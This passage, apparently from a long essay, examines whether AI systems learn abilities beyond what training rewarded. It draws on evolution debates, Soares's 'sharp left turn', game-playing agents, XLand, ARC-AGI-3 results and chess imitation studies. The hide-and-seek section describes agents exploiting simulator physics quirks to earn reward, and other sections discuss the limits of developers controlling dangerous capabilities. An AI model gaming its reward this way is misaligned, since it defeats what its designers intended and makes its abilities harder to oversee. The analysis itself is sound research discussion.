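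Readers of the post accepted its conclusion more readily than its reasoning. Yudkowsky had called it a mathematical truth that a GPT's training task is harder than being a human. One reviewer replied that the task of being a human has no ceiling at human intelligence either, since more intelligent people do better at it. According to the reviewer, Yudkowsky then fell back on the narrower claim that human ability is not enough to solve the model's task. Another commenter pointed out that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system can reach.

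Even with these objections, text prediction still rewards improvement above the human level. Models may not achieve that improvement, and Yudkowsky himself did not expect GPTs to factor large numbers. In the list of primes, a wrong factor is useless however close it is to the right one, so a model has no series of small improvements to follow. Ngo was worried about this sort of flat stretch, where small improvements earn no reward.

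In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that a language model merely predicts the next word only in the sense that a person merely predicts the next sensation. People can still do algebra, so the simplicity of a training score is a poor guide to the abilities a system uses to score well.

Because "reward" here includes lower loss, factoring counts as a rewarded skill, and the argument is consistent with even the strong version of the claim. But it refutes the assumption that a developer can infer the limit on a model's capabilities from the abilities of the people who wrote its training data. Silver and Sutton relied on that assumption when they described human data as a ceiling. How far actual models have surpassed those people has to be measured.

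### Did evolution reward mathematics?

Humans are the most popular example of learning that went beyond what was rewarded. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce. Humans can now prove theorems and build rockets, although their distant ancestors were not selected for either ability.

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, thought the theory could not account for the human brain. In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), he argued that selection makes an animal only slightly better than its rivals and can't prepare it for a future need. Yet prehistoric skulls were about as large as modern ones, and he could see no use that early humans would have had for the notions of number and form behind arithmetic and geometry. By his reasoning, selection should have given them a brain slightly better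 than an ape's, but they had one "very little inferior to that of a philosopher". Wallace concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human development.

Some of his evidence was worthless. He compared living peoples by the size of their skulls, and believed those he called savages needed hardly more intellect than animals do. But the puzzle doesn't depend on these prejudices. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* (2022) still describes human intelligence as seemingly far beyond what life on the savannah required.

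The American philosopher Chauncey Wright replied to Wallace the same year in *Limits of Natural Selection* (1870). He suggested that whatever people can do beyond their needs is incidental to powers that are directly useful. He thought the essential power was language. Inventing and using arbitrary signs might take more brain power than anything an animal does, and abstract reasoning was only a further step in the same direction. Many supposedly separate faculties were probably "simple combinations or easy extensions" of others. As evidence, he noted that an individual needs only education, not further natural selection, to acquire the philosopher's abilities. He compared this to suction, which many animals use to feed. The same physical principle works a pump, but nobody says that these animals have a faculty they don't need.

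Biologists now have standard terms for such cases. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* explains *exaptation*, in which a trait that evolved for one function takes on another, and describes how selection for one trait can also produce others that have no use of their own. On Wright's account, evolution rewarded the components and mathematics came from combining them, which is close to the moderate version of the claim about training environments. If evolution is the training process, human mathematics refutes the strong version but not the moderate one.

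### Rocket engineers and their textbooks

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) draws on the human example to predict that some AI system will eventually generalise well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He points out that humans reached the moon without many generations in which the worst rocket engineers died off. Soares calls this transition the *sharp left turn*. He mainly worries that the system's good behaviour will not carry over along with its abilities. That worry is about propensities, but his argument starts from the prediction about capabilities.

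Soares expects capabilities to spread because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He argues that a simple logical structure underlies these lessons, just as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about adding up and sharing out bags of apples. He compares good capabilities to a well that draws systems in from many starting points. This is the argument that one procedure can serve many tasks, with thinking as the procedure. Soares does not measure how similar the lessons are. As evidence that progress can be abrupt, he notes that humans suddenly overtook other animals in feats such as flying fast and high.

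Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that this comparison uses the wrong training process. A brain learns during its owner's life. At a conservative two updates per second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Pope calculates that if only one part in 10,000 were passed on, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

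Pope attributes the sudden rise of humans to the removal of a bottleneck that AI training doesn't have, since developers put most of their computation into training one large model and don't discard the results after each small step. The breadth of human ability came from a growing supply of what he calls training data, chiefly science. A rocket engineer, for example, has studied physics and earned marks and a salary for getting it right. He infers that evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in generality "without corresponding extensions of the training data".

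Research on how people acquire new kinds of thinking supports this. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* argues that people build stable, information-rich environments in which abilities such as reading and mathematics can develop. It proposes that small changes in social tolerance, self-control, working memory and attention were enough to begin this process in minds much like those of chimpanzees.

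Pope's history is oversimplified, because songbirds and chimpanzees also learn from their elders, though what they pass on does not build up as human knowledge does. Pope argues that once we understand the mechanism behind the human jump and see that AI development lacks it, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI altogether. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. Byrnes takes a middle position in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He says evolution is not a great analogy for AGI, and he finds reasons for both reassurance and concern in a different analogy.

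Engineers learn physics from their culture, but someone had to discover that physics before it could be taught. The first people to do geometry, for example, had no one to learn it from. Each generation went slightly beyond what its teachers knew and tested the results against the world. Even if no individual ever made a large leap, people collectively enlarged their own training environment without outside help.

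An AI system might do the same. Pope himself lists this as one way AI progress could become very fast, giving the example of a system that sets up a rapid cycle of gathering and analysing new biological data to improve at bioengineering. His reply to Soares is therefore reassuring only about systems that cannot extend their own training. A developer who controls everything a model learns from can still hope to limit it by limiting the environment, but that hope is weaker if the model chooses its own experiments and learns from them.

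### Observers always come from an environment that sufficed

Ngo had a different objection to the human example. Whether general intelligence arises on one in two planets with animal life or only one in a billion, anyone who asks how often it arises must live on a planet where it did. Its appearance on Earth therefore can't favour one hypothesis over the other. Human evolution proves that some environment is sufficient to produce general intelligence, but it doesn't show how many are.

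Ngo concedes that the example would be better evidence if a careful search found nothing special in our ancestors' circumstances. But there are many candidates, including large groups, cooked meat, cooperative hunting, long childhoods, the benefits of teaching, dexterous fingers and a flexible voice. If general intelligence needed all of them at once, the combination would be hard to reproduce in a training environment. Richens and colleagues suggest instead that general cognitive abilities could have emerged from simple tasks, without any special environmental or social cause. In their theorem, even simple navigation tasks require a solitary agent to have a world model if it must succeed without practice, perhaps because failure would kill it.

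To get around the selection effect, Ngo asks what would happen if another species had as many neurons as humans do, in a brain that kept its old size and weight and needed no energy. The species then evolves for a hundred million years with no humans around, but only its brain can change. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should reach it under these conditions. Ngo expects that most would get better at what they already do and never reach advanced mathematics or scientific laws. Many animals are too solitary to benefit from communication. Others can't handle complex tools, or would soon dominate their rivals so completely that more intelligence wouldn't help.

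A reader suggested elephants as an illustration, since they are long-lived and social, have huge brains and can manipulate objects. Ngo accepted the example but said the relevant claim is that elephants would not have reached human-level intelligence if evolution had continued. The fact that they did not reach it is almost no evidence for that claim, because if they had, elephants would be the ones asking why primates had failed.

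The experiment cannot be run, so its result is only Ngo's intuition, and he admits that it does not fully avoid the selection effect. Chimpanzees share most of our evolutionary history. If some ancient feature such as sexual selection was essential, many living species would have it for the same reason we do, and easy paths would look more common than they are.

The selection effect also applies to only part of the case from evolution. It explains why we shouldn't be surprised that our environment produced general reasoners, but not why they can do so much more than it rewarded, since a species could wonder about its origins without being able to leave its planet. Ngo's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that general intelligence comes easily, but a weak reason to doubt that a general reasoner would have abilities nobody rewarded. And if Byrnes is right about language, AI developers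 may not need to rediscover our ancestors' circumstances, because they can train on the language those circumstances produced.

### Can anything refute the moderate version?

The evolution debate also exposes a weakness in the moderate version. Its defenders can explain mathematics by saying that evolution rewarded counting and language, and spaceflight by saying that it rewarded throwing, planning and toolmaking. If a language model does something that seems entirely new, they will surely find some component of it in the trillions of words of training text. Because the claim fits every possible result, it predicts nothing, and a developer who relied on it would learn which components mattered only after the dangerous ability had appeared.

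The other side has a similar problem, since its supporters can explain every failure to generalise by saying that the system was not yet general enough. Soares raises the charge of unfalsifiability against his own view, though the view in question is about how hard alignment is. He answers that he is naming in advance some findings that he would not count as evidence against him, and admits that, inconveniently, sceptics will probably remain sceptical until it is too late. He writes that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might systems that pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. But he can't specify the thresholds and hopes to recognise them when he sees them.

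When people explain traits by their usefulness, they are tempted to invent a use for every trait afterwards. Wallace had found a better approach three years before he published his essay on the limits of natural selection, and Wright retells the story as an example of how to test such an explanation. Many caterpillars are brightly coloured and don't hide, even though birds eat caterpillars. Wallace reasoned that these caterpillars must taste bad and that their colours warn birds away. In March 1867 he put the idea to the Entomological Society so that members could test it the following summer. His explanation would have failed if birds had eaten the bright caterpillars as readily as the green ones. Two years later, two British naturalists published extensive experiments with birds, reptiles and spiders that confirmed it.

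A defender of the moderate version can do the same by naming the components before training and predicting from them. For a software exploit, the list might be the four steps given earlier: reading unfamiliar code, finding an input that makes it fail, writing a program that supplies the input, and turning the failure into control of the machine. Researchers would then reward one set of models for all four steps and another set for only three, never rewarding either for a complete exploit. If the moderate version is true, the first set may produce a working exploit, but the second set cannot, however much it practises its three steps. A working exploit from the second set would therefore refute either the claim or the list.

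The components have to be specific enough that a model could lack one. "Processing symbols" is too general, because training rewards every language model for it. Whoever writes the list also has to decide in advance whether combining steps is a separate skill. Suppose a model's success rates on the four steps, each tested alone, are 90%, 80%, 90% and 50%. If combining them takes no extra skill and the steps succeed independently, the model should complete about 32% of exploits. A rate near zero would suggest that combining steps is a further component, which training did not reward. A rate of 80% would suggest that the model has found a route that isn't on the list.

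The moderate version could fail such a test, which would make it a real hypothesis about learning, at least for abilities that somebody had broken down into components beforehand. Researchers have begun to run tests of this type on language models, using components they can measure before RL starts. But nobody can list the components of a dangerous ability that nobody has yet imagined, so the moderate version makes no prediction about those abilities that anyone could check in time.

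## Agents trained in games and simulated worlds

Testing the moderate version requires a complete record of what a learner was rewarded for. Nobody has such a record for a language model trained on trillions of words, but for an agent that learns by playing a game, it consists of only the rules, the score and the other players. If the training environment limits a learner's abilities, the limit should be easiest to see in these agents.

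### AlphaZero and self-play

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from nothing but the rules. Its neural network looks at a position and gives a probability *p* for each possible move, along with a forecast *v* of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Before each move, a search explores promising continuations and arrives at better move probabilities, π. When the game ends with result *z*, training lowers

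loss = (*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is small if the network forecast the result correctly. The second is small if the network's immediate judgement agrees with the choice it reached after searching. The third is a form of regularization that penalizes large weights.

AlphaZero played both sides of every training game with the newest version of its network, so the results stayed fairly even however strong it became. Even results help because a learner gets little information from a result it could have predicted. If a player wins with probability *q* and there are no draws, the variance of the result *z* (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) is 4*q*(1 − *q*), which is 1 for evenly matched players and about 0.004 for someone who wins one game in a thousand. A beginner who trained only against a world champion would lose nearly every game and learn almost nothing, like any RL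 model whose attempts all fail. Self-play avoids this problem without requiring designers to invent intermediate rewards.

After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program built on human expertise. It then played Stockfish 100 times without losing. During training, it also discovered on its own the twelve openings that people play most often.

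None of this made AlphaZero good at anything else. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) acknowledges that AlphaZero could not learn another game without starting from scratch. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) is referring to the learning algorithm, which worked on three games, when it calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong. The trained networks were as narrow as any earlier chess program, and self-play had only made the opponent harder to beat at the same game.

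AlphaZero is nevertheless weak evidence for the strong version of the claim, that a learner acquires abilities only at the tasks it is rewarded for. Each network's inputs and outputs represent the board and moves of a single game, so the chess network cannot place a stone on a Go board. Even if chess had taught it something general, nobody could have observed the transfer. A fair test requires an agent that can attempt the new task.

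### Hide-and-seek

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI ran such a test in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They placed two teams of agents in a simulated playground with walls, boxes and ramps. Hiders earned +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the reverse. The seekers could not move during a short preparation phase. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but earned no direct reward for doing so.

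The agents went through six stages. At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. The hiders then learned to build a shelter from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over its walls with a ramp. In response, the hiders used the preparation phase to put the ramps out of reach. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers called box surfing. Finally, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes in place before the seekers could move.

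As in chess, each team's progress made the game harder for the other. But the teams also had to learn new skills in response, since seekers had no use for a ramp until hiders built walls. The environment became richer during training even though its designers didn't change it.

OpenAI's *emergent tool use*, an article about the study, says the researchers did not know their environment supported some of these strategies. Agents could box surf because they moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator let them do so while standing on a box they were holding. Packt Hub lists other surprises. Some hiders used a quirk of the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders took a box and ran away with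 it endlessly.

These exploits are consistent with the strong version, because each helped an agent earn reward. But they undermine its main practical use, which is predicting a system's future abilities from its list of training tasks. The agents here had only one training task, hide-and-seek, and box surfing still surprised the researchers, even though they had chosen the reward and could inspect the simulator as much as they liked.

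An agent may fail to learn an ability that its environment rewards. OpenAI found that agents trained with larger batches of experience per update learned to defend against ramps, while agents trained in the same environment with smaller batches did not learn to do so within the number of games allowed.

The researchers then gave the hide-and-seek agents five new tests of memory and object handling, with some further training on each. They compared these agents with untrained agents and with agents that had earned reward for exploring unfamiliar arrangements. The hide-and-seek agents narrowly beat both groups on three of the five tests. They could place boxes precisely enough to build a shelter during the game, but they could not use this skill in other contexts with only a little extra training. OpenAI attributed this to the agents having learned skills in a tangled form that was hard to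 adapt. It predicted that agents would develop more reusable skills in environments where they had to use each skill in many ways.

### Millions of tasks in XLand

Two years later, DeepMind built an environment of this type called XLand, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021). XLand is a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the landscapes and the games. A goal combines simple relations, for example "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent". About 200 such relations can define more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. The agent receives a description of its goal but does not see its reward, so it has to judge from what it observes whether it has succeeded.

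Each XLand agent in the final generation trained on 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games and 4,000 landscapes. The researchers reserved other tasks for testing, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agent earned reward on every generated test task that a person could have solved, though it only had to be in a rewarded position for one moment out of 900. On a set of harder tasks designed by hand, it averaged 39% of the highest conceivable score without any practice. After half an hour of training on one of these tasks, a new agent averaged 9%, while the XLand agent reached 77%.

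This result refutes the strong version if each game counts as a separate task, but it does not refute the moderate version, which requires only that the component skills have earned reward. Stooke and colleagues point out that their agents never played hide-and-seek in training but often played games where the goal was to see another player who was busy with something else. Finding and following a player had therefore earned reward many times.

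The same is probably true of the most striking behaviour in the study. In one test, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp, a situation it had never faced in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Training had rewarded lifting, freezing and climbing, but never building a ramp. The researchers acknowledge that the throwing may only have been what the agent did out of habit when it did not know what to do.

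When a chasm separated the agent from its target, the agent fell in and stayed there. No training landscape had contained a place without an exit, so training had never rewarded caution near an edge. The agent also failed when it had to build several ramps, and when it had to lead another player, who was following it, to a particular floor. It never tried to find out how that player would react. After half an hour of practice it could do this last task reliably, so the missing skill cannot have been far beyond its abilities.

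The choice of tasks mattered as much as their number. DeepMind's system accepted a task for training only if the agent did not already score highly, did reliably better than random actions, and could not succeed by luck. This kept the agent on tasks where it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, as self-play does for a chess program. Performance fell by about 65% when the researchers removed this filter. The set of possible tasks was the same with or without it, so a forecaster who knew everything XLand could reward could not have predicted from that alone which agent would result.

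A second version of XLand had hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team trained an agent called AdA to discover such rules through trial and error. Given several attempts at each new task, AdA improved about as quickly as human players did. Agents trained on 25 billion tasks did better on unfamiliar tasks than agents trained on 200 million.

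AdA learned how to learn, but only among XLand's shapes, colours and physics. Neither version of the environment rewarded reading, arithmetic or programming, and nothing in the studies suggests the agents could do any of them. This is a problem for Cannell's plan to raise general reasoners in sealed worlds, because his agents would need to be far more general than these.

### How many tasks does a general solution take?

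XLand is too complicated to show exactly when an agent stops relying on familiar tasks and learns something general. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied a much simpler case in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on problems where the only thing to learn is a rule for turning some numbers into another number.

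In each problem, the transformer sees a series of examples (*x*, *y*) and has to predict the next *y*. Each *x* is a list of eight numbers. The hidden rule is a list of eight weights, *w*, and

*y* = *w* · *x* + noise

The researchers varied the number of different rules in training, *M*, from a handful to about a million. Every problem used one of these *M* rules with new examples.

A transformer can do well in two ways. It can memorise the *M* rules and work out which of them best fits the examples, or it can calculate a rule from the examples alone. The second method is ridge regression, a standard statistical technique whose estimate is

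*ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*

where *X* and *y* contain the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose, in a one-number version of the problem, that training contained only the rules *y* = 2*x* and *y* = −3*x*, and that the new examples fit *y* = 5*x*. The memoriser will answer with 2*x*, the closer of the two rules it knows. Ridge regression will get close to 5*x*.

Transformers trained on few rules behaved like the memoriser and failed on new rules, while those trained on many behaved like ridge regression and solved new rules almost as well as any method could. In the main experiment, the change came between roughly 16,000 and 33,000 rules (2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵). Further training made models below this threshold behave more like the memoriser and models above it more like ridge regression.

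Memorising is the best possible strategy for the training problems at any *M*, because no other rules occur in them. The transformers above the threshold therefore learned a method that was slightly worse at the task they trained on and much better at tasks they had never seen. This result is hard to explain under the strong version, but it fits the argument that varied tasks favour a general procedure, at least for a learner with limited memory and training time.

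The threshold applies to one small network and one family of problems, so it can't be used to estimate how many coding exercises would produce a general programmer. Every new rule was also a weighted sum, so the models generalised only within the family they were trained on. Training on 33,000 weighted sums teaches a model to find others, but doesn't reward it for learning rules of another form, such as products or cycles.

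### Noise is not variety

Random disturbances during training expose an agent to more situations, but they don't always improve its performance. *The Indoor-Training Effect*, by Bono, Madan and colleagues in an MIT-led group, added noise to the rules of Atari games, so that the same action in the same situation could have different results. Agents trained without the noise sometimes played the noisy version better than agents trained on it, although agents are usually expected to do best when they train under the conditions in which they will later play.

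The name "indoor training effect" comes from tennis, where a beginner may learn strokes faster on an indoor court than in the wind. Researchers found the effect across 60 variations of games including Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, though it did not always occur. Agents trained without noise tended to do better than agents trained with it when both explored the same parts of the game. Training with noise could work better when it led an agent to explore different parts. This suggests that noise is useful when it leads an agent to something worth learning, and otherwise makes it harder to tell which actions worked.

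*Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern using cellular automata. In the simplest kind, a row of cells changes step by step, and each cell's next state, on or off, depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next state for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some rules soon produce a blank row or a repeating pattern, others produce patterns that look random, and a few produce structures that move and interact.

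The researchers trained small language models, each to predict a different one of these automata. They then tested how well the models could learn to solve reasoning puzzles and predict chess moves. Models trained on the complex rules did best. Models trained on simple or repetitive rules did worse, and those trained on highly chaotic rules often did too. The models had read no human text, so any advantage must have come from the automata. The advantage was in learning the tasks, since the models still needed training on puzzles and chess before they could attempt either.

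### From games to mathematics

Larger effects appear in models already trained on a lot of text. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) had Alibaba's language model Qwen3-4B-Base play simple games against itself and rewarded it only for winning. One was Kuhn poker, which uses three cards and has a single round of betting. After training on Kuhn poker alone, the model scored 8.6% higher on mathematics tests and 8.4% higher on tests of general reasoning. Imitating 25,000 expert games helped less. As in chess, it was important that the opponent improved along with the learner, because models trained against a fixed opponent learned to exploit its weaknesses.

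In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) similarly used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model on image-based games such as Snake, and the model got better at mathematics problems that involve pictures. That stage of training contained no equations, worked solutions or mathematical diagrams.

Kuhn poker doesn't reward algebra, but these results are weaker evidence for transfer than they seem, because both models had already learned mathematics. Alibaba had pretrained them on huge collections of text that included it, and for Qwen3 had added material written to teach it. Training on poker may have taught the models methods that help in both settings, such as going through cases and estimating the value of a choice, which they then applied to the mathematics they had already learned. AlphaZero's chess network had evaluated more cases than any model trained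 on poker, but it had learned no mathematics to apply that method to.

The result is therefore consistent with the moderate version of the claim, since pretraining had rewarded the mathematical components and the games rewarded a way of using them. It is still a concern for developers who hope to control a model's abilities by choosing its RL tasks. If winning at cards can improve a model's algebra, harmless training might also improve any dangerous skill whose components the model has already read about. Researchers can more easily study how much RL adds to a base model, and how much it only brings out, with mathematics and code than with games.

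### General models in unfamiliar games

Researchers can also do the reverse and place a general model in a closed world it has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced 135 small games for this purpose, made by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The designers excluded words, numbers and cultural symbols, and avoided resemblances to existing video games. They kept a game only if at least two out of ten people who had never seen it before could finish it.

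The score depends on efficiency. If a capable human needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model gets about (*h*/*a*)² for that level, and later levels count for more. A model that takes 100 actions where the human takes 10 gets 1%. The foundation stops a model after about five times as many actions as the human needs, so a model that finished every level right at that limit would earn only about 4%. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%, so it must have finished few levels.

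Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose very quickly. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score in July was 7.78%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% in November, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

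Part of this rise comes from better elicitation. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. When ARC Prize used an adapter that preserved the model's own reasoning between turns, GPT-6 Astra's score rose to 99.9%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% with an adapter. The adapter supplied no knowledge of the games, so the standard score had greatly understated what the model could do.

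Older models were also more capable than their scores indicated. Zeng and colleagues built a *harness*, the software around a model that controls its inputs and memory. Their harness has the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model's weights. The comparison somewhat overstates the harness's benefit, because they reran games with low scores and counted the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its own system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

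However, a harness can also contain its designers' intelligence. In an early test, researchers developed harnesses after seeing three of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a different one. GPT-6 Astra seems to have needed less help of this kind. ARC Prize observed it turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in its own shorthand. This is close to the method that Zeng and colleagues had to build into their harness two months earlier.

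### Had the models practised on similar games?

The models might have done so well because their developers had trained them on thousands of similar games. The two earlier ARC tests, which consisted of puzzles with coloured grids, offer a precedent. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training. A developer can easily have a model invent puzzles in bulk, solve them and check the solutions, and then train it on the successful reasoning. Once a model has practised on millions of puzzles, most test items resemble one of them.

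The new test is harder to prepare for in this way. The foundation scores models on private games that it deliberately made different from the public ones. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. But the private games still share a grid, a set of controls and a general style with the public ones. A developer could have generated many lookalikes after seeing the public games in March, and the largest increase in scores came between July and September. This timing is consistent with training on lookalikes, but also with an improvement in general ability, which was rapid in the same months.

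XLand and the regression experiment suggest that training on games similar to the private ones could teach a model a general method for exploring a grid, guessing its rules and planning, though it would not let the model memorise the private games themselves. Success on the private games would then be real transfer within a family of tasks. Without such training, the model would have had to transfer what it learned from text, programming and mathematics, which are much less similar to the games.

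*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to this year's ARC Prize competition built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model with public weights. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It had no internet access, and Frieder trained no weights on the test games. The agent tested guesses with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. However, Frieder did train parts of the system on records of agents at work, and one of the submissions used weights from reinforcement learning. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single one.

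The agent worked out the rules in those files by experimenting in the game, and training gave it only the skill to do so. This weakens any safety plan that depends on withholding facts, including Cannell's, although a grid game is far easier to figure out than a laboratory or a well-defended computer network.

*ARC-AGI-3* argued in the spring that models reason well only in fields that their training data cover and where a computer can check the answers. By September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in games designed to require no specialised knowledge. Either it had trained on similar games, or reasoning carries over to new fields more than the paper argued. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, accepts that the system builds symbolic models of its surroundings,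 but says the key question is how robust this ability is. An experimenter could test this by changing what all the games have in common, for example by replacing the grid with sound, adding chance events or letting the rules change during play. If the models had mainly practised on similar games, their advantage over human beginners should disappear.

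## Whether a model trained on human text can exceed its authors

During pretraining, a language model only predicts what people have already written, so it can't test its guesses the way a player of an unfamiliar game can test a guess about the rules by making a move. Silver and Sutton concluded that human writing sets an upper limit on what a model can know. If they are right, a model trained only on text could be no more skilled at causing harm than the most skilled people who wrote that text, though it might be faster and cheaper.

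### What computation cannot add

The idea of a ceiling has a precise form in the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. Let *W* be a fact about the world, *X* the text that people have written about it, and *Y* anything a computer works out from *X*. Then

I(*Y*; *W*) ≤ I(*X*; *W*)

Here I(*X*; *W*) is the number of bits by which reading *X* reduces a reader's uncertainty about *W*. The inequality holds for any computation, as long as the computer has no other source of information about *W*.

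Suppose a coin lies under a cup and the only text about it is a note by a witness who is right 90% of the time. Before reading the note, a model has 1 bit of uncertainty about which side is up. The note removes about 0.53 bits, leaving 0.47. However long the model thinks about the note, its best guess will be wrong 10% of the time.

The limit on what a model can learn from human text depends on everything it has read, not on what the best-informed author knew. Human writing as a whole may imply a great deal that no single author knows. For example, if three witnesses are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a reader who goes with the majority of their notes will be right 97.2% of the time.

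The inequality also does not limit what a model can learn about questions that need no outside information. The rules of chess determine which positions are winning, and mathematical axioms determine which theorems follow. AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess and became stronger than the best existing chess program.

### What a limited learner gains from computation

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that standard information theory describes such cases badly because it assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. For that learner, the rules of chess already contain every good strategy, so AlphaZero's training would have added almost nothing. A real learner has to find the strategies through computation and then store them. Finzi and colleagues propose *epiplexity* (short for epistemic complexity) as a measure of the structure that a learner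 with limited computation can extract from data.

To define it, they consider every program that can predict the data *X* within a time limit *T*, and choose the program *P* that makes this total as small as possible:

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

|*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. For the chosen program, |*P*| is the epiplexity of the data, and the other term measures what still looks random to a learner with that much time. Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers train neural networks and estimate how much information each one absorbs. Their simpler estimate uses the same subtraction as excess description length.

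In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, the rows of on-off cells that also appeared in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied one rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They did this for three rules that are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. Rule 15 produces repeating patterns, which the models mastered quickly because there was little to learn. Rule 30 produces rows that look random, and the models made no progress. Rule 54 produces structures that move and interact, and the models kept improving as training went on, learning much more structure than they did from the other rules. With Rule 54, computation had created learnable structure from random rows and a very short rule.

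Another experiment tests the argument that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. A program made a random table of the probabilities that each of eight symbols follows each of the others. It printed part of the table, then 512 symbols generated from the full table. The program only had to look up probabilities, but a model predicting its output had to look up the visible ones and estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far. The trained models reached the theoretical loss for a predictor that does both, so they had learned a method of estimation that the program never used.

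Even the order of the data can affect what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, placing the final position either after the moves or before them. Both formats contain the same information in the standard sense. Working out a position from the moves is easy, but predicting the moves from the final position takes a better understanding of the board. Models trained on the harder format absorbed more structure. After further training, they were much better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles.

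The researchers also compared types of data and found that web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, in which more than 99% of the information looked random to the models. This difference may help explain why training on text has produced broader abilities than training on pictures. But epiplexity measures only how much a model learns, and Finzi and colleagues stress that a high value doesn't guarantee success at any particular task.

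None of these results conflicts with the data processing inequality. Mastering rule 54 gives a model no new information about the world outside the automaton. Computation can give a learner new skills and let it derive new consequences from its data, but it can't supply a measurement that nobody has made.

### How imitation can beat the imitated

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Transcendence* that a model trained only to imitate people can outperform them, much as the majority view of three witnesses can be right more often than any one witness. They trained small transformers on game records from Lichess, an online chess server, limiting each model to games by players below a certain skill rating. The models learned to predict the next character of each record, without seeing a board or being told the rules or how good the players were.

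The researchers then rated the models by having them play against Stockfish at several levels. The models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 each reached a rating of about 1500. The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

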